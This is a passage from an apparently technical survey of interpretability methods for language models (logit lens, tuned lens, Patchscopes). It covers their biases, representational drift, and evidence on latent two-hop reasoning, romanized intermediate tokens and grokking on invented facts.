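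Activation patching gives better evidence, though for a smaller claim. Datta and colleagues paired prompts that had different correct counts, where the model favored the right answer to the first prompt. They then copied the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from the first run into the second. This moved the model away from the first prompt's answer by about 10 to 15 percent of the difference between the two runs, whereas a head that helped with counting should have moved it towards that answer. So at least one component pushes against the correct count, even when the model favors it. It is still unclear how much of the failure such components explain.

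### Romanized words before the target script

Predictions depart from steady refinement in another way when a model writes a word in a non-Latin script. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) had Llama-2-13B convert the Malayalam word for "tiger", pronounced "kaduva", into Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the lens showed the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" in Latin letters, and only afterwards the Devanagari characters, even though the model had not been asked for Latin text.

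To measure how common this is, they used the latent fraction from *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025). For one layer, it is the share of generation steps, averaged over words, at which the lens gives some piece of the romanized word a probability above 0.1. Saji and colleagues had studied translation, word repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks. When Gemma-2 9B translated from English, they found romanized pieces in six of seven languages, all but Chinese. The fraction was at most about 0.01 at the first token of a word and reached about 0.2 at the last. They avoided the tuned lens because a correction trained to match the final output might hide the romanized stage.

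Gurgurov and colleagues looked at the last ten layers of five Llama and Aya models as they transliterated about 130 words from Malayalam, and also from Greek, into five other scripts each. Romanized pieces appeared with all five models, and more often than in the earlier tasks. In many settings they still appeared in only a minority of cases. Some may be accidental, because the scoring accepts fragments of the romanized word, and a fragment of one or two letters can match by chance.

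Both groups suggest that Latin script is an intermediate step between a word's meaning or sound and its written form. The Latin spelling may instead be only a competing way to write the same word, ranked highest until the final layers promote the requested script. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, not as causal evidence.

Their interventions fit the runner-up reading at least as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the outputs of five late attention heads on romanized Hindi prompts with the outputs from the same prompts in Devanagari. Doing this at every generation step made the model switch to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Setting the outputs of ten such heads to zero turned 20 percent of the answers to Devanagari prompts into Latin script but changed none of the answers to romanized prompts. Latin script therefore looks like a default that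 a few heads override. Showing that the model uses the romanized word as a step would require removing that word from the middle layers and finding that the model could no longer write it in Devanagari.

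## GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the tuned lens

The logit lens fails on some models that predict text well. Belrose and colleagues tried it on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model that the research group EleutherAI built in the style of GPT-3. They used a more forgiving variant that nostalgebraist devised in 2021 for the GPT-Neo models, which passes each middle state through the model's last layer before decoding it. Even so, on a prompt from the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer, the lens gave no plausible prediction before layer 21 of 32. The plain lens also did badly on BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and on OPT-125M, where it often returned the input token.

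Belrose and colleagues attribute the failures to a readout that favors some tokens regardless of the prompt and to hidden-state coordinates that change from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a small learned map at each layer.

### A readout biased towards some tokens

The logit lens sets all later updates to zero, which is harmless only if those updates average about zero. Suppose the later layer in the toy model of Paris, Rome and "the" added (1.5, 0) for every prompt. Every middle readout would then understate Paris by 1.5 logits, and the rise of Paris at the next layer would not depend on the prompt.

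To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens at a given layer and once for the final output. They then computed the KL divergence between the two averages in bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives tokens, on a weighted geometric average, a sixteenth of their average probability in the final output. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models of very different size trained on the same data, differ by 0.0068 bits.

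A bias this large undermines the common description of a lens plot as showing a model changing its mind. Belrose and colleagues point out that a rational agent's beliefs don't move in a predictable direction. If the lens always underrates certain tokens in the middle layers, one could bet on those tokens at the lens's odds and win on average. The bias also affects rank measures, since a bridge entity's MRR may rise across layers only because a bias against its token fades.

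However, a lens can have low bias without being informative. For example, one that ignored the hidden state and always returned the model's average word frequencies would have zero bias.

### Drift between layers

Representational drift is a change in how successive layers lay out information in the hidden state. The rotated model described earlier is an extreme case that someone built on purpose, and Belrose and colleagues looked for milder drift in ordinary models. For each layer of Pythia-12B they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. They compared two layers' matrices, C and D, with a cosine similarity:

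similarity = (sum of C_ij × D_ij) / (‖C‖ × ‖D‖)

where ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of C's squared entries. The score is 1 when the matrices match up to an overall scale.

Two coordinates with very large variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison of covariances between layers. With those removed, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, and the unembedding matrix is fitted to that layer's coordinates.

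Covariance is indirect evidence, because it would also change if every feature kept its direction but the layers stored different features. Belrose and colleagues ran a better test by applying the map trained for one layer at another and measuring how much the prediction loss rose. The loss rose only a little between neighboring layers, and it rose more where the covariances were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78), so the covariance measure does track something that affects decoding.

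### One learned map per layer

The tuned lens adds one step before the usual decoding. For a hidden state h at layer l,

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

The matrix A_l corrects for drift by converting layer l's coordinates to the final layer's. The vector b_l stands in for the average of the missing updates, which corrects for bias. Together they form an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus an offset. In the rotated toy model, a suitable A_l would undo the quarter turn, and Rome would be the top word again.

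Training leaves the whole model frozen, including its normalization and unembedding matrix. Each A_l starts as the identity matrix and each b_l as zero, so the tuned lens begins as an exact copy of the logit lens. The model then processes ordinary text. At every position, training compares the lens's distribution with the model's own final distribution p and adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce

loss = average over positions of KL(p, tuned lens(h))

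Belrose and colleagues ran 250 such steps with 262,144 tokens in each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, not the word that comes next in the text. This training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model hasn't learned, as training a probe on true labels can. Reusing the model's unembedding matrix also keeps the lens small. For the largest GPT-2, each map has about 2.6 million parameters, compared with 80 million for a new unembedding matrix. Belrose and colleagues also tried training a new unembedding matrix for each layer, but this took many more steps and often gave worse predictions.

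### How much the predictions improve

The main comparison uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that a readout gives to the true next token. A perfect predictor scores 1, and a readout that gives every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability scores 50,257.

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Works reasonably well | Lower perplexity |
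| GPT-Neo-2.7B | Nothing plausible before layer 21 on the test prompt; bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers | Plausible words much earlier; far lower bias |
| BLOOM-560M | Often returns the input token | Substantially lower perplexity, with or without the model's last layer included in the lens |
| OPT-125M | Same input-token problem as BLOOM | Lower perplexity |
| Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B | Perplexity varies widely between models | Lower perplexity at every layer, and more alike across models |

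These gains are large, but the training loss measures almost the same thing as perplexity. They show that middle-layer states contain a good deal of information about the model's final prediction, and that an affine map can extract it.

Belrose and colleagues ran a less circular check on 11 multiple-choice tasks. For each question, they found the layer after which Pythia-12B's top answer stopped changing, and they used 143 checkpoints to find the training step after which its final answer stopped changing. Questions that the model learned late also tended to settle in later layers. With the tuned lens, the rank correlation between layer and training step was positive for every task, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. The logit lens gave a lower correlation on 8 of the 11 tasks. On one of those 8, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59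 with the tuned lens. These results support using the tuned lens to find when a prediction settles, which is the purpose it was trained for.

Lens readouts are also harder to compare across training checkpoints, because they may change when the lens is refitted or, if one lens is used throughout, when the model's internal coordinates drift. Fine-tuning seems to cause little drift, since a lens trained on LLaMA-13B did nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model derived from it, as one trained on Vicuna directly. Early pretraining probably changes the coordinates much more.

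### Do the lens's directions matter to the model?

A learned map could base its predictions on features that correlate with the output but that the model never uses. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by erasing directions from the hidden state. They replaced the state's component along a direction with that component's average over the dataset, because setting it to zero might have produced a state that never occurs in practice. They measured a direction's influence as the average KL divergence between the output before and after the erasure.

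Belrose et al. first searched for the direction with the most influence on the tuned lens, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then erased each direction from the model's hidden states and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

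A direction could still matter to both the lens and the model but push their outputs towards different words. To test this in Pythia-160M, Belrose and colleagues replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text chosen at random, then compared how the lens's and the model's outputs changed. The changes agreed more in later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

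These results are good evidence that the tuned lens draws on information the model also uses, but they don't show that the words it displays describe that information correctly. This matters a lot for intermediate entities.

### How the map can hide an intermediate entity

In the question about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the bridge entity is "spider" and the answer is "eight". Suppose the vocabulary is spider, eight and six, each with its own coordinate, and W_U is the identity. The state at a middle layer encodes the animal but not the number, so it is (2, 0, 0). Later layers retrieve the number and add (−2, 2, 0), which gives (0, 2, 0).

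| Readout of the middle state | spider | eight | six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Tuned lens, if A_l moves the first coordinate to the second | 11% | 79% | 11% |

If most of the training text with this state ends in "eight", training favors the second row. That row matches the final output exactly, so its loss is zero, compared with 1.36 for the logit lens. The tuned lens would then show "eight" at a layer where the model has computed only "spider", because the lens's map has done the second hop itself.

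This lens would also pass both erasure tests. Erasing the first coordinate from the middle state removes "eight" from the tuned lens's readout. It also removes "eight" from the model's output, because the later layers use that coordinate to identify the animal. The direction affects both in the same way, even though the word the lens displays misrepresents what the layer holds.

In a real model, the same map is applied at every position in ordinary text, including positions where a state containing "spider" leads to "spider". Training makes the map a compromise weighted by how often each outcome occurs, so the tuned lens in effect shows what such a state usually leads to. The skipping should therefore be worst for a bridge entity with one very common continuation, and in small models trained on little besides two-hop queries.

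*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports this behavior in practice. On prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output. The paper rates it below even the plain logit lens for inspecting such steps, based partly on a three-way test with known intermediates. The paper also built a lens for words of several tokens by averaging the hidden states at positions where the model was about to say a given word. That lens, too, sometimes jumped to the answer in early layers. The two methods differ in most details, but both fit a linear predictor of what the model will say, so the fitting target is probably the cause. Barez and colleagues list the problem among the tuned lens's main limitations.

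The tuned lens can disagree with the model's final output even though it is trained on that output. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. The models' final accuracy fell to chance, but the tuned lens was more accurate at an earlier layer. This fits the account above. In ordinary text, a state that favors the right answer usually leads to that answer, so the lens displays it even when later layers copy the prompt's mistakes.

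Two 2026 papers show drawbacks of the tuned lens's correction in other settings. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* looked for the best layer of Gemma-2-2B at which to add a vector that pushes the model towards a chosen answer. At layer 22, the tuned lens raised the paper's readability score for geography questions from 0.26 to 0.70. But the plain lens was more useful for choosing a layer. Steering at its highest-scoring layer worked nearly as well as steering at the best of all 26 layers in four of five task families, while the same method with the tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens's highest-scoring layer gave 8 percent of the best possible effect. An added vector passes through the model's own later layers, not through the tuned lens's learned map, so a layer can score well with the tuned lens and still respond poorly to steering.

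*LatentLens* (2026) compared the lenses at the positions where a language model takes in parts of an image. The tuned lens raised the share of interpretable readouts in only one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, by 1.8 percentage points, and lowered it in the other three. A plausible reason is that such models usually aren't trained to predict anything at image positions, which would make their final output there a poor target for the tuned lens to imitate.

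### The 2026 test on a legible transformer

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, applied a learned lens to a model with 12 layers and 125 million parameters that was designed to be easier to interpret. Its feed-forward units combine values between 0 and 1 using operations like "A and B" or "A and not B", and training pushes those values towards 0 or 1. Each unit's output to the residual stream is unconstrained, so reading it still requires a lens.

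In the middle layers, the logit lens had a decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, while a learned linear lens reached 0.30 to 0.36. Oskin doesn't define this accuracy, but in work of this kind it usually means the share of positions where the lens's top word matches either the model's final top word or the true next word. Either way, it measures how well a middle layer predicts the output, so a layer that clearly showed "spider" as an intermediate step toward "eight" would be counted as wrong.

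Oskin's lens also differs from the original in how it is fitted. It uses ridge regression, which minimizes

sum over positions of ‖A_l h + b_l − h_final‖² + λ‖A_l‖²

where the last term keeps the entries of A_l small. This tries to reproduce the whole final state, including parts that barely affect the choice of word, whereas the KL loss counts only the resulting probabilities. Both methods still aim at the end of the network.

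Oskin decoded what each layer's attention and feed-forward blocks added when the model completed "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". With the logit lens, related words appeared only in layers 9 to 11. With the learned lens, "worst" already ranked fifth for the feed-forward block at layer 3, and "opposite" ranked first for the block at layer 5. The attention output at layer 5 gave "ever", "imaginable" and "possible", which suit a superlative. Oskin concludes that the middle layers work out the abstract structure, a superlative and its antonym, and the last layers choose the word.

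The early "worst" is weak evidence for this because it is the final answer, and a map fitted to final states may simply have predicted it. "Opposite" is stronger evidence. The model was not about to write that word, so predicting the final answer doesn't explain it. Its appearance therefore suggests that a learned lens can sometimes show an intermediate step. But this is one prompt in one small model, and Oskin did not test whether removing the "opposite" component made "worst" disappear. The comparison also favors the learned lens, because its column shows each addition at whichever position looked most relevant, while the logit lens column always uses the last position. For instance, the layer-5 attention words in the learned lens column come from the position of "of".

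Oskin also counted how many feed-forward units write something that decodes to a nameable category of words. With the logit lens, 38.7 percent did. Counting units readable with either lens raised this to 65.3 percent, and in one middle layer the share rose from 15 to 73 percent. Oskin attributes the gain to undoing a rotation, but also finds that units within a layer don't all share one set of coordinates. A map fitted to the whole state therefore makes some units easier to read and others harder.

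Part of the gain may come from the lens rather than the units. Giving each unit two chances to pass can only raise the count, and Oskin reports no baseline for random vectors. Belrose and colleagues ran a baseline in a similar test on Pythia-125M, which scored how similar in meaning the top decoded words were. The tuned lens raised the score from 0.116 to 0.167 for one set of directions from the attention weights, and from 0.070 to 0.116 for shuffled weights, which should mean nothing.

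## Bridge entities in pretrained language models

Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for a word other than the one the model is about to write. One of their prompts is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Here h is "Superstition", r1 is "singer", the bridge entity b is Stevie Wonder, r2 is "mother" and the answer t is Lula. The model has to give the mother's name without first writing "Stevie Wonder". If it still goes through Stevie Wonder to reach the answer, the logit lens might show his name at the end of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'".

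### Does the description bring up the name?

Yang and colleagues measure this with an entity recall score, ENTREC:

ENTREC = log(lens probability of the first token of b)

They read it at the last token of the description. English usually puts the relations first, so this token is often the end of h, and the state is S[l, h] for layer l. The next word is "is", so "Stevie" is unlikely to be the top prediction, and the raw score is not very informative. They therefore compared scores between prompts. They changed the entity in one test, for example to "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the relation in the other, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". A prompt passes if the original wording gives Stevie Wonder a higher score than the altered one. Half of the prompts would pass by chance.

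They built 45,595 prompts of 52 types from the database Wikidata and ran them on three sizes of Llama 2. The table gives the pass rate at the best layer, along with the results of a second-hop test explained below.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The results behind these averages differ widely by type of question. In the 70B model, 38 of the 52 types passed the relation test more than 80 percent of the time at their best layer.

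The description affects the score, but word association could produce much of the effect. Suppose "singer" raises the logit of "Stevie" by 1 in any context, and "Superstition" raises it by 2. Changing either word then lowers the score, so the model passes both tests without combining the two words. In the 7B model, the entity test gave its best result at the last layer, where ENTREC is just the model's log probability of "Stevie" as the next token.

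Another problem is that some bridge entities start with the same token. The dataset includes the University of Mumbai and the University of Birmingham, and a prompt pair that swaps one for the other can't show whether the model recalled the right university.

As a control, Yang and colleagues added a comma after the description so that the singer's name could naturally follow, as in "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder". In most middle and late layers of the 7B model, nudging the hidden state to raise ENTREC usually made "Stevie" more likely after the comma. ENTREC therefore tracks something that later layers can use, but the control doesn't show that the model uses it when it has to name the mother.

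### Does the name affect the answer?

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues compared the model's output on the two-hop prompt with its output on "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If p and q are the two output distributions,

consistency = −½ [H(p, q) + H(q, p)]

where H is cross-entropy, the average of −log(probability) when one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from the other. A higher score means more similar outputs. This works even if the model is wrong about who the mother is, since what matters is whether it gives the same answer both ways.

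They then calculated whether a tiny change to the hidden state, in the direction that raises ENTREC fastest, would also raise consistency. This test is more specific than patching the whole state, but it records only the sign of the effect, so a prompt passes even if strengthening "Stevie" barely affects the answer.

The pass rate was 61 to 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for a randomly initialized model, and it did not improve with model size. The number of question types that passed more than 80 percent of the time fell from 10 in the 7B model to 5 in the 70B model.

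Yang and colleagues treat success on both tests as a sign of two-hop reasoning. With the entity test, up to 46 percent of prompts passed both in the 7B model, compared with 25 percent by chance. But if the two tests were unrelated, their best pass rates of 71 and 64 percent would give a joint rate of about 45 percent, so the joint figure adds little evidence that the two hops work together. The evidence is stronger for particular types of prompt, such as those about the anthem of a country identified by its capital, where both tests succeeded for 66 to 82 percent of prompts in every model.

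### Patchscopes: decoding a state by generating text

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated where in the network each hop happens. They built 82,020 queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity b is John Lennon and the answer t is Yoko Ono. To remove easy guesses, they dropped a query if the model still gave the right answer when part of the prompt was missing. They would drop this one if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

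Instead of relying on the logit lens, they mainly used Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. It works as follows:

1. Run the query and save one hidden state, for example the one at "Imagine" after layer 8.
2. Run a second prompt that lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends with "x".
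3. At some layer, replace the state at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue writing.

If the model writes about John Lennon, the saved state contained enough information to produce his name. The logit lens is a special case of this method that inserts the saved state after the last layer, where only the normalization and unembedding remain.

Patchscopes can find entities that the lens misses. It passes an early state through layers that can process it, even if the output matrix can't decode the name directly. The second prompt is also meant to draw out a description of an entity, whereas the original position leads to "is". The method also generates text, so it can recover a full name.

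In Llama 2 13B, Biran and colleagues decoded the bridge entity from two groups of hidden states at the end of the description. States from early layers worked when inserted into a layer that had others after it. States from late layers worked almost only when inserted after the final layer. Inserting a state there is roughly what the logit lens does, so the researchers would have missed the early group if they had used only the lens.

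Ghandeharioun and colleagues give an example of an entity forming in these early layers, using the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. Decoding this token gave a description of Wales at the first two layers, of the title "Princess of Wales" at layers 4 and 5, and of Diana herself at layer 6.

The extra computation also makes the results harder to interpret. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information. A state might contain only "Imagine" and "performer", and the remaining layers might retrieve John Lennon during the second prompt. Lennon would then be decodable from layer 8 even if the original run hadn't retrieved him by then. The tuned lens has a similar problem, but Patchscopes can compute more of the answer itself because it uses the model's own layers. Biran and colleagues argue that if the model can extract the entity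 from a state in one prompt, it can probably do so while answering the query. That is plausible, but it doesn't show when the model does so.

### Where the bridge and the answer appear

The table shows how often Biran and colleagues decoded each entity from correctly answered queries, and the average layer where it first appeared. The last column gives the share of incorrectly answered queries whose answers they could correct with back-patching, described below.

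| Model (layers) | Bridge, end of description | Answer, end of prompt | Failed queries repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 73%, layer 16.2 | 41–42% |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 71%, layer 16.9 | 32–36% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 74%, layer 13.5 | 39–47% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 | 57–58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 80%, layer 14.1 | 56–66% |
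| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 77%, layer 13.5 | 62–63% |

In all six models, the bridge entity appears at the end of the description before the answer appears at the end of the prompt. To test whether information moves between these positions, Biran and colleagues blocked attention from one to the other for seven layers at a time, and looked for the bridge entity at the last token. At least one of their methods detected a transfer in 78 to 97 percent of correctly answered queries, mostly in the middle layers. They conclude that early layers resolve the first hop and later layers resolve the second.

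The decoding rates are generous because each state was decoded three times at every possible target layer, which gives about 96 chances to produce the right name in a 32-layer model. The order in which the bridge entity and the answer appear is also less clear at the last token alone. The bridge entity sometimes appears there too, but in Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models it appeared later on average than the answer. In the 70B model, the averages were layer 35.2 for the bridge and 30.7 for the answer. These averages cover different sets of prompts, so they don't show that the model found the answer first, but they suggest that the last token can hold a readable answer without first holding a readable bridge.

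### Back-patching: giving the second hop more layers

Biran and colleagues also studied queries that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. They could decode the bridge entity at the end of the description in 41 to 78 percent of these failures, so a decodable bridge entity is not enough for a correct answer.

They propose that the model sometimes identifies the bridge entity too late. A transformer runs each layer once. If it retrieves John Lennon at layer 20, but the layers that can retrieve his spouse are 10 to 18, the second lookup can use only the layers after 20. Back-patching tests this explanation by saving a state from a later layer, then running the same prompt again with that state inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. This lets the model process the state with layers it has already used.

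Back-patching repaired between 32 and 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and the position. However, a failure counts as repaired if any pair of layers produces the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Some of the failures may have been near misses that many disturbances could correct. A good control would insert the same number of altered states that contain no extra progress on the query. The finding that back-patching preserved all the correct answers has the same weakness, because it requires only one harmless pair per query.

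The evidence that queries fail because the bridge entity appears too late is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge appeared at layer 8.9 on average in successful queries and at layer 11.9 in failed ones. In Llama 2 7B the delay was only 0.2 layers, and in two of the six models the bridge appeared slightly earlier in failed queries. Late appearance probably explains some errors, but these averages don't support it as the general cause.

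Ghandeharioun and colleagues got a similar improvement by moving the state from the end of the first step to the place where the second step needed it. On 46 queries where Vicuna 13B could state both facts, accuracy rose from 20 to 50 percent. They again counted a query as correct if the move worked for any pair of layers, and the method required them to know which words expressed which step.

### Two hops from facts in the prompt

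A model can also be given both facts in its prompt, so it doesn't need to have learned them in pretraining. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on prompts that each contained five unrelated chains of two facts, one linking h to b and the other linking b to t. The prompt ended with one of the five h's, and the model had to give the matching t. The entities changed roles from prompt to prompt, so memorizing facts didn't help.

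For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned to pick one of the five possible answers at random. Around step 800 its accuracy rose abruptly, and it became nearly perfect. To see how it told answers from bridges, Guo and colleagues applied the lens to value states, the vectors that an attention head copies from one position to another. They decoded the third-layer value states at the answer tokens and averaged the logits:

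| Training step | The answer token itself | Bridges earlier in the prompt | Bridges later in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 7.14 | −1.55 | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 11.50 | −4.80 | −0.05 |

Each answer token promotes itself and suppresses the bridges that came before it. Since later bridges are unaffected, which tokens are suppressed must depend on the prompt. At step 400, the last position attends equally to the second entity of every fact. The positive and negative contributions for the bridges cancel, leaving the five answers about equally likely.

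The trained model uses a different method. In the second layer, the last position attends to the bridge that follows the queried h and copies it. In the third layer, it uses that bridge to find t. The computation therefore depends on the bridge even though, at that stage, the value states in the table give bridges strongly negative logits. Someone who looked only for highly ranked words in those states would wrongly conclude that bridges didn't matter.

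Guo and colleagues could establish this because the model was small enough to trace through its attention patterns, and skipping its feed-forward blocks barely changed its accuracy. Their evidence for larger models is behavioral. Adding a single distracting chain to the prompt roughly halved the probability Llama2-7B assigned to the right answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain, the model also handled prompts with four. These results are consistent with the same two-step lookup but don't show that the model uses it.

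### Longer chains of facts

Later lens work has mostly confirmed that intermediate answers tend to appear first. *Optimizing Multi-Hop Document Retrieval Through Intermediate Representations* (Lin, Liu and Liu, 2025) found this order in several open models with the plain logit lens. But this order may not hold for longer questions. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on queries with two to four hops. For two-hop queries, the bridge entity still appeared at the end of h before the answer appeared at the last token. For four-hop queries in Llama 3 8B, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

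Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall several possible entities early and select among them later, so they don't have to finish one hop before starting the next. The result is less consistent in GPT-J, the other model they tested. In its unfiltered four-hop results, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5, though GPT-J answered only 42 such queries correctly.

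Patchscopes is also hardest to trust when decoding early layers, since most of the network still runs after the patch and could finish the reasoning itself. To test whether the model uses a state, Liu and colleagues replaced it with one from a run where they had added noise to h. In Llama 3 8B, replacing early-layer states at the last token had much less effect than replacing those at h. The early answer may therefore be readable in that model without contributing much to the output. In GPT-J, the early states at the last token mattered more.

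### Shortcuts and unknown training data

A model may answer a two-hop query without using the bridge. If "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often appear together in its training data, it can learn to connect them directly. Biran and colleagues' filters catch only some of these cases, because "The spouse of Imagine is" is an odd prompt, and a model could fail it but still rely on the association when answering the two-hop query.

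Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, tried to exclude such cases by removing every query whose h and t appeared together in any of the 4.8 billion documents they searched. They also removed queries that a model could answer with h or the first hop missing. They then tested each of 41 models on the remaining queries for which it could recall both facts.

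The results depended heavily on the kind of bridge. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, answered 84.5 and 82.6 percent of questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only 5.7 and 6.7 percent when it was a year. Larger models did slightly better overall. Scores were about three times as high on average on a comparison set without the safeguards against shortcuts, so earlier studies may have considerably overestimated this ability.

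Patchscopes showed the same pattern in Mistral 7B, recovering country bridges more often than year bridges even though the model could recall both facts in every query tested. This supports the 2024 view that forming a bridge helps a model answer, though countries and years differ in many other ways. Yang, Kassner and colleagues suggest that facts about countries appear together more often in training data.

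More recent evidence also suggests that this ability is limited. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested a simple birth-year question whose answer depends on an unnamed person. Models began to beat random guessing only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

Unlike most pretrained models, OLMo 7B has training data that are public in their original order, so people outside the developer can check which facts appeared together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues examined 557 of its checkpoints and found 110 two-hop queries for which it learned both single facts and probably wasn't guessing. It answered 13 of these two-hop queries correctly at some point, and for 12 of them it had learned the single facts first. Because h and t never appeared in the same training sequence, the model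 is unlikely to have answered by associating them directly. Thirteen successes are too few to show how common this is, and the order of learning doesn't show that the model used the bridge.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models from scratch on invented facts, which gave them full control over what the models had seen. They found that bridge entities emerged layer by layer in these models.

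## A small transformer that learns to combine facts late in training

Wang and colleagues also trained a model from scratch on invented facts and tracked bridge entities during training. The model first memorized its two-hop training queries and only much later learned to answer new ones. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking, which Power and colleagues first described on small algorithmic tasks. During the delay, the lens readouts changed even on queries the model already answered correctly.

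### The invented facts

The facts form a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 of these relations, each leading to another random entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. Because the links are random, the model can't infer one fact from the others and has to store each of them.

Wang and colleagues split the 40,000 facts into 38,000 in-distribution (ID) facts and 2,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) facts. The training set contained every fact on its own, plus a random sample of the two-hop queries that combine two ID facts (II queries). No two-hop query in training used an OOD fact. An entity has about 19 ID facts on average, so there are about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 possible II queries.

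The ratio φ is the number of two-hop training queries per ID fact. At φ = 7.2, the model trains on 273,600 queries that combine two ID facts (II queries), which is 38 percent of all possible II queries. The remaining II queries test whether the model can combine facts that it has practised combining in other queries. Queries that combine two OOD facts (OO queries) test whether it can combine facts that it has only seen alone.

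The model followed GPT-2's design, with 8 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. The training loss covered only the last token of each sequence, which is b for a single fact (h, r1, b) and t for a two-hop query.

### The delay

At φ = 7.2, accuracy on the training data passed 99 percent after about 14,000 steps, or roughly 23 passes through the data. Accuracy on unseen II queries had not exceeded 9.2 percent by then, but it kept improving and was nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Accuracy on OO queries was still zero after 2 million steps.

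The 9.2 percent is low but well above chance. A random guess among 2,000 entities is right 0.05 percent of the time, and a model that knew b and picked one of its 20 facts at random would score 5 percent. So the model could probably combine some facts before it had finished memorizing.

Wang and colleagues varied φ from 3.6 to 18.0 and found that models generalized faster at higher ratios. At 18.0, accuracy on unseen II queries reached 96.7 percent before training accuracy had leveled off, so there was almost no delay. But that training set contains about 95 percent of all II queries. The number of entities mattered much less. With φ fixed at 9.0, models trained on 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities needed about the same number of passes through the data to go from fitting the training queries to answering new ones.

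In *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the published version of the paper, Wang, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rerun the experiments extensively and give no error bars. The steady trend across ratios partly makes up for this.

### Following two tokens through training

The lens analysis uses a separate run with φ = 9.0, so its curves and the accuracy figures above come from different models. The measurement works as follows:

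1. Draw 300 two-hop queries at random from the training set.
2. Run them through one checkpoint and keep two hidden states for each, S[5, r1] and S[5, r2].
3. Decode both states with the checkpoint's own final normalization and output matrix.
4. Compute the MRR of b at S[5, r1] and of r2 at S[5, r2] over the 300 queries.
5. Repeat for the other checkpoints.

Wang and colleagues plot both MRRs over the first 300,000 steps and mark the point where training accuracy levels off as the start of grokking. The bridge entity ranks high throughout grokking. The MRR of r2 rises markedly during this period, while accuracy on unseen II queries also climbs. With 300 queries, the standard error of an MRR is at most about 0.03, so the choice of queries is unlikely to explain the rise.

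The model answers these 300 queries correctly at every checkpoint from the start of grokking onwards, so the rise in r2 must reflect a change in how it reaches answers it already gets right. Accuracy on unseen queries can't show this change, because the model might have learned a new method for new queries and kept its memorized answers for the old ones.

### Why the bridge is readable from the start

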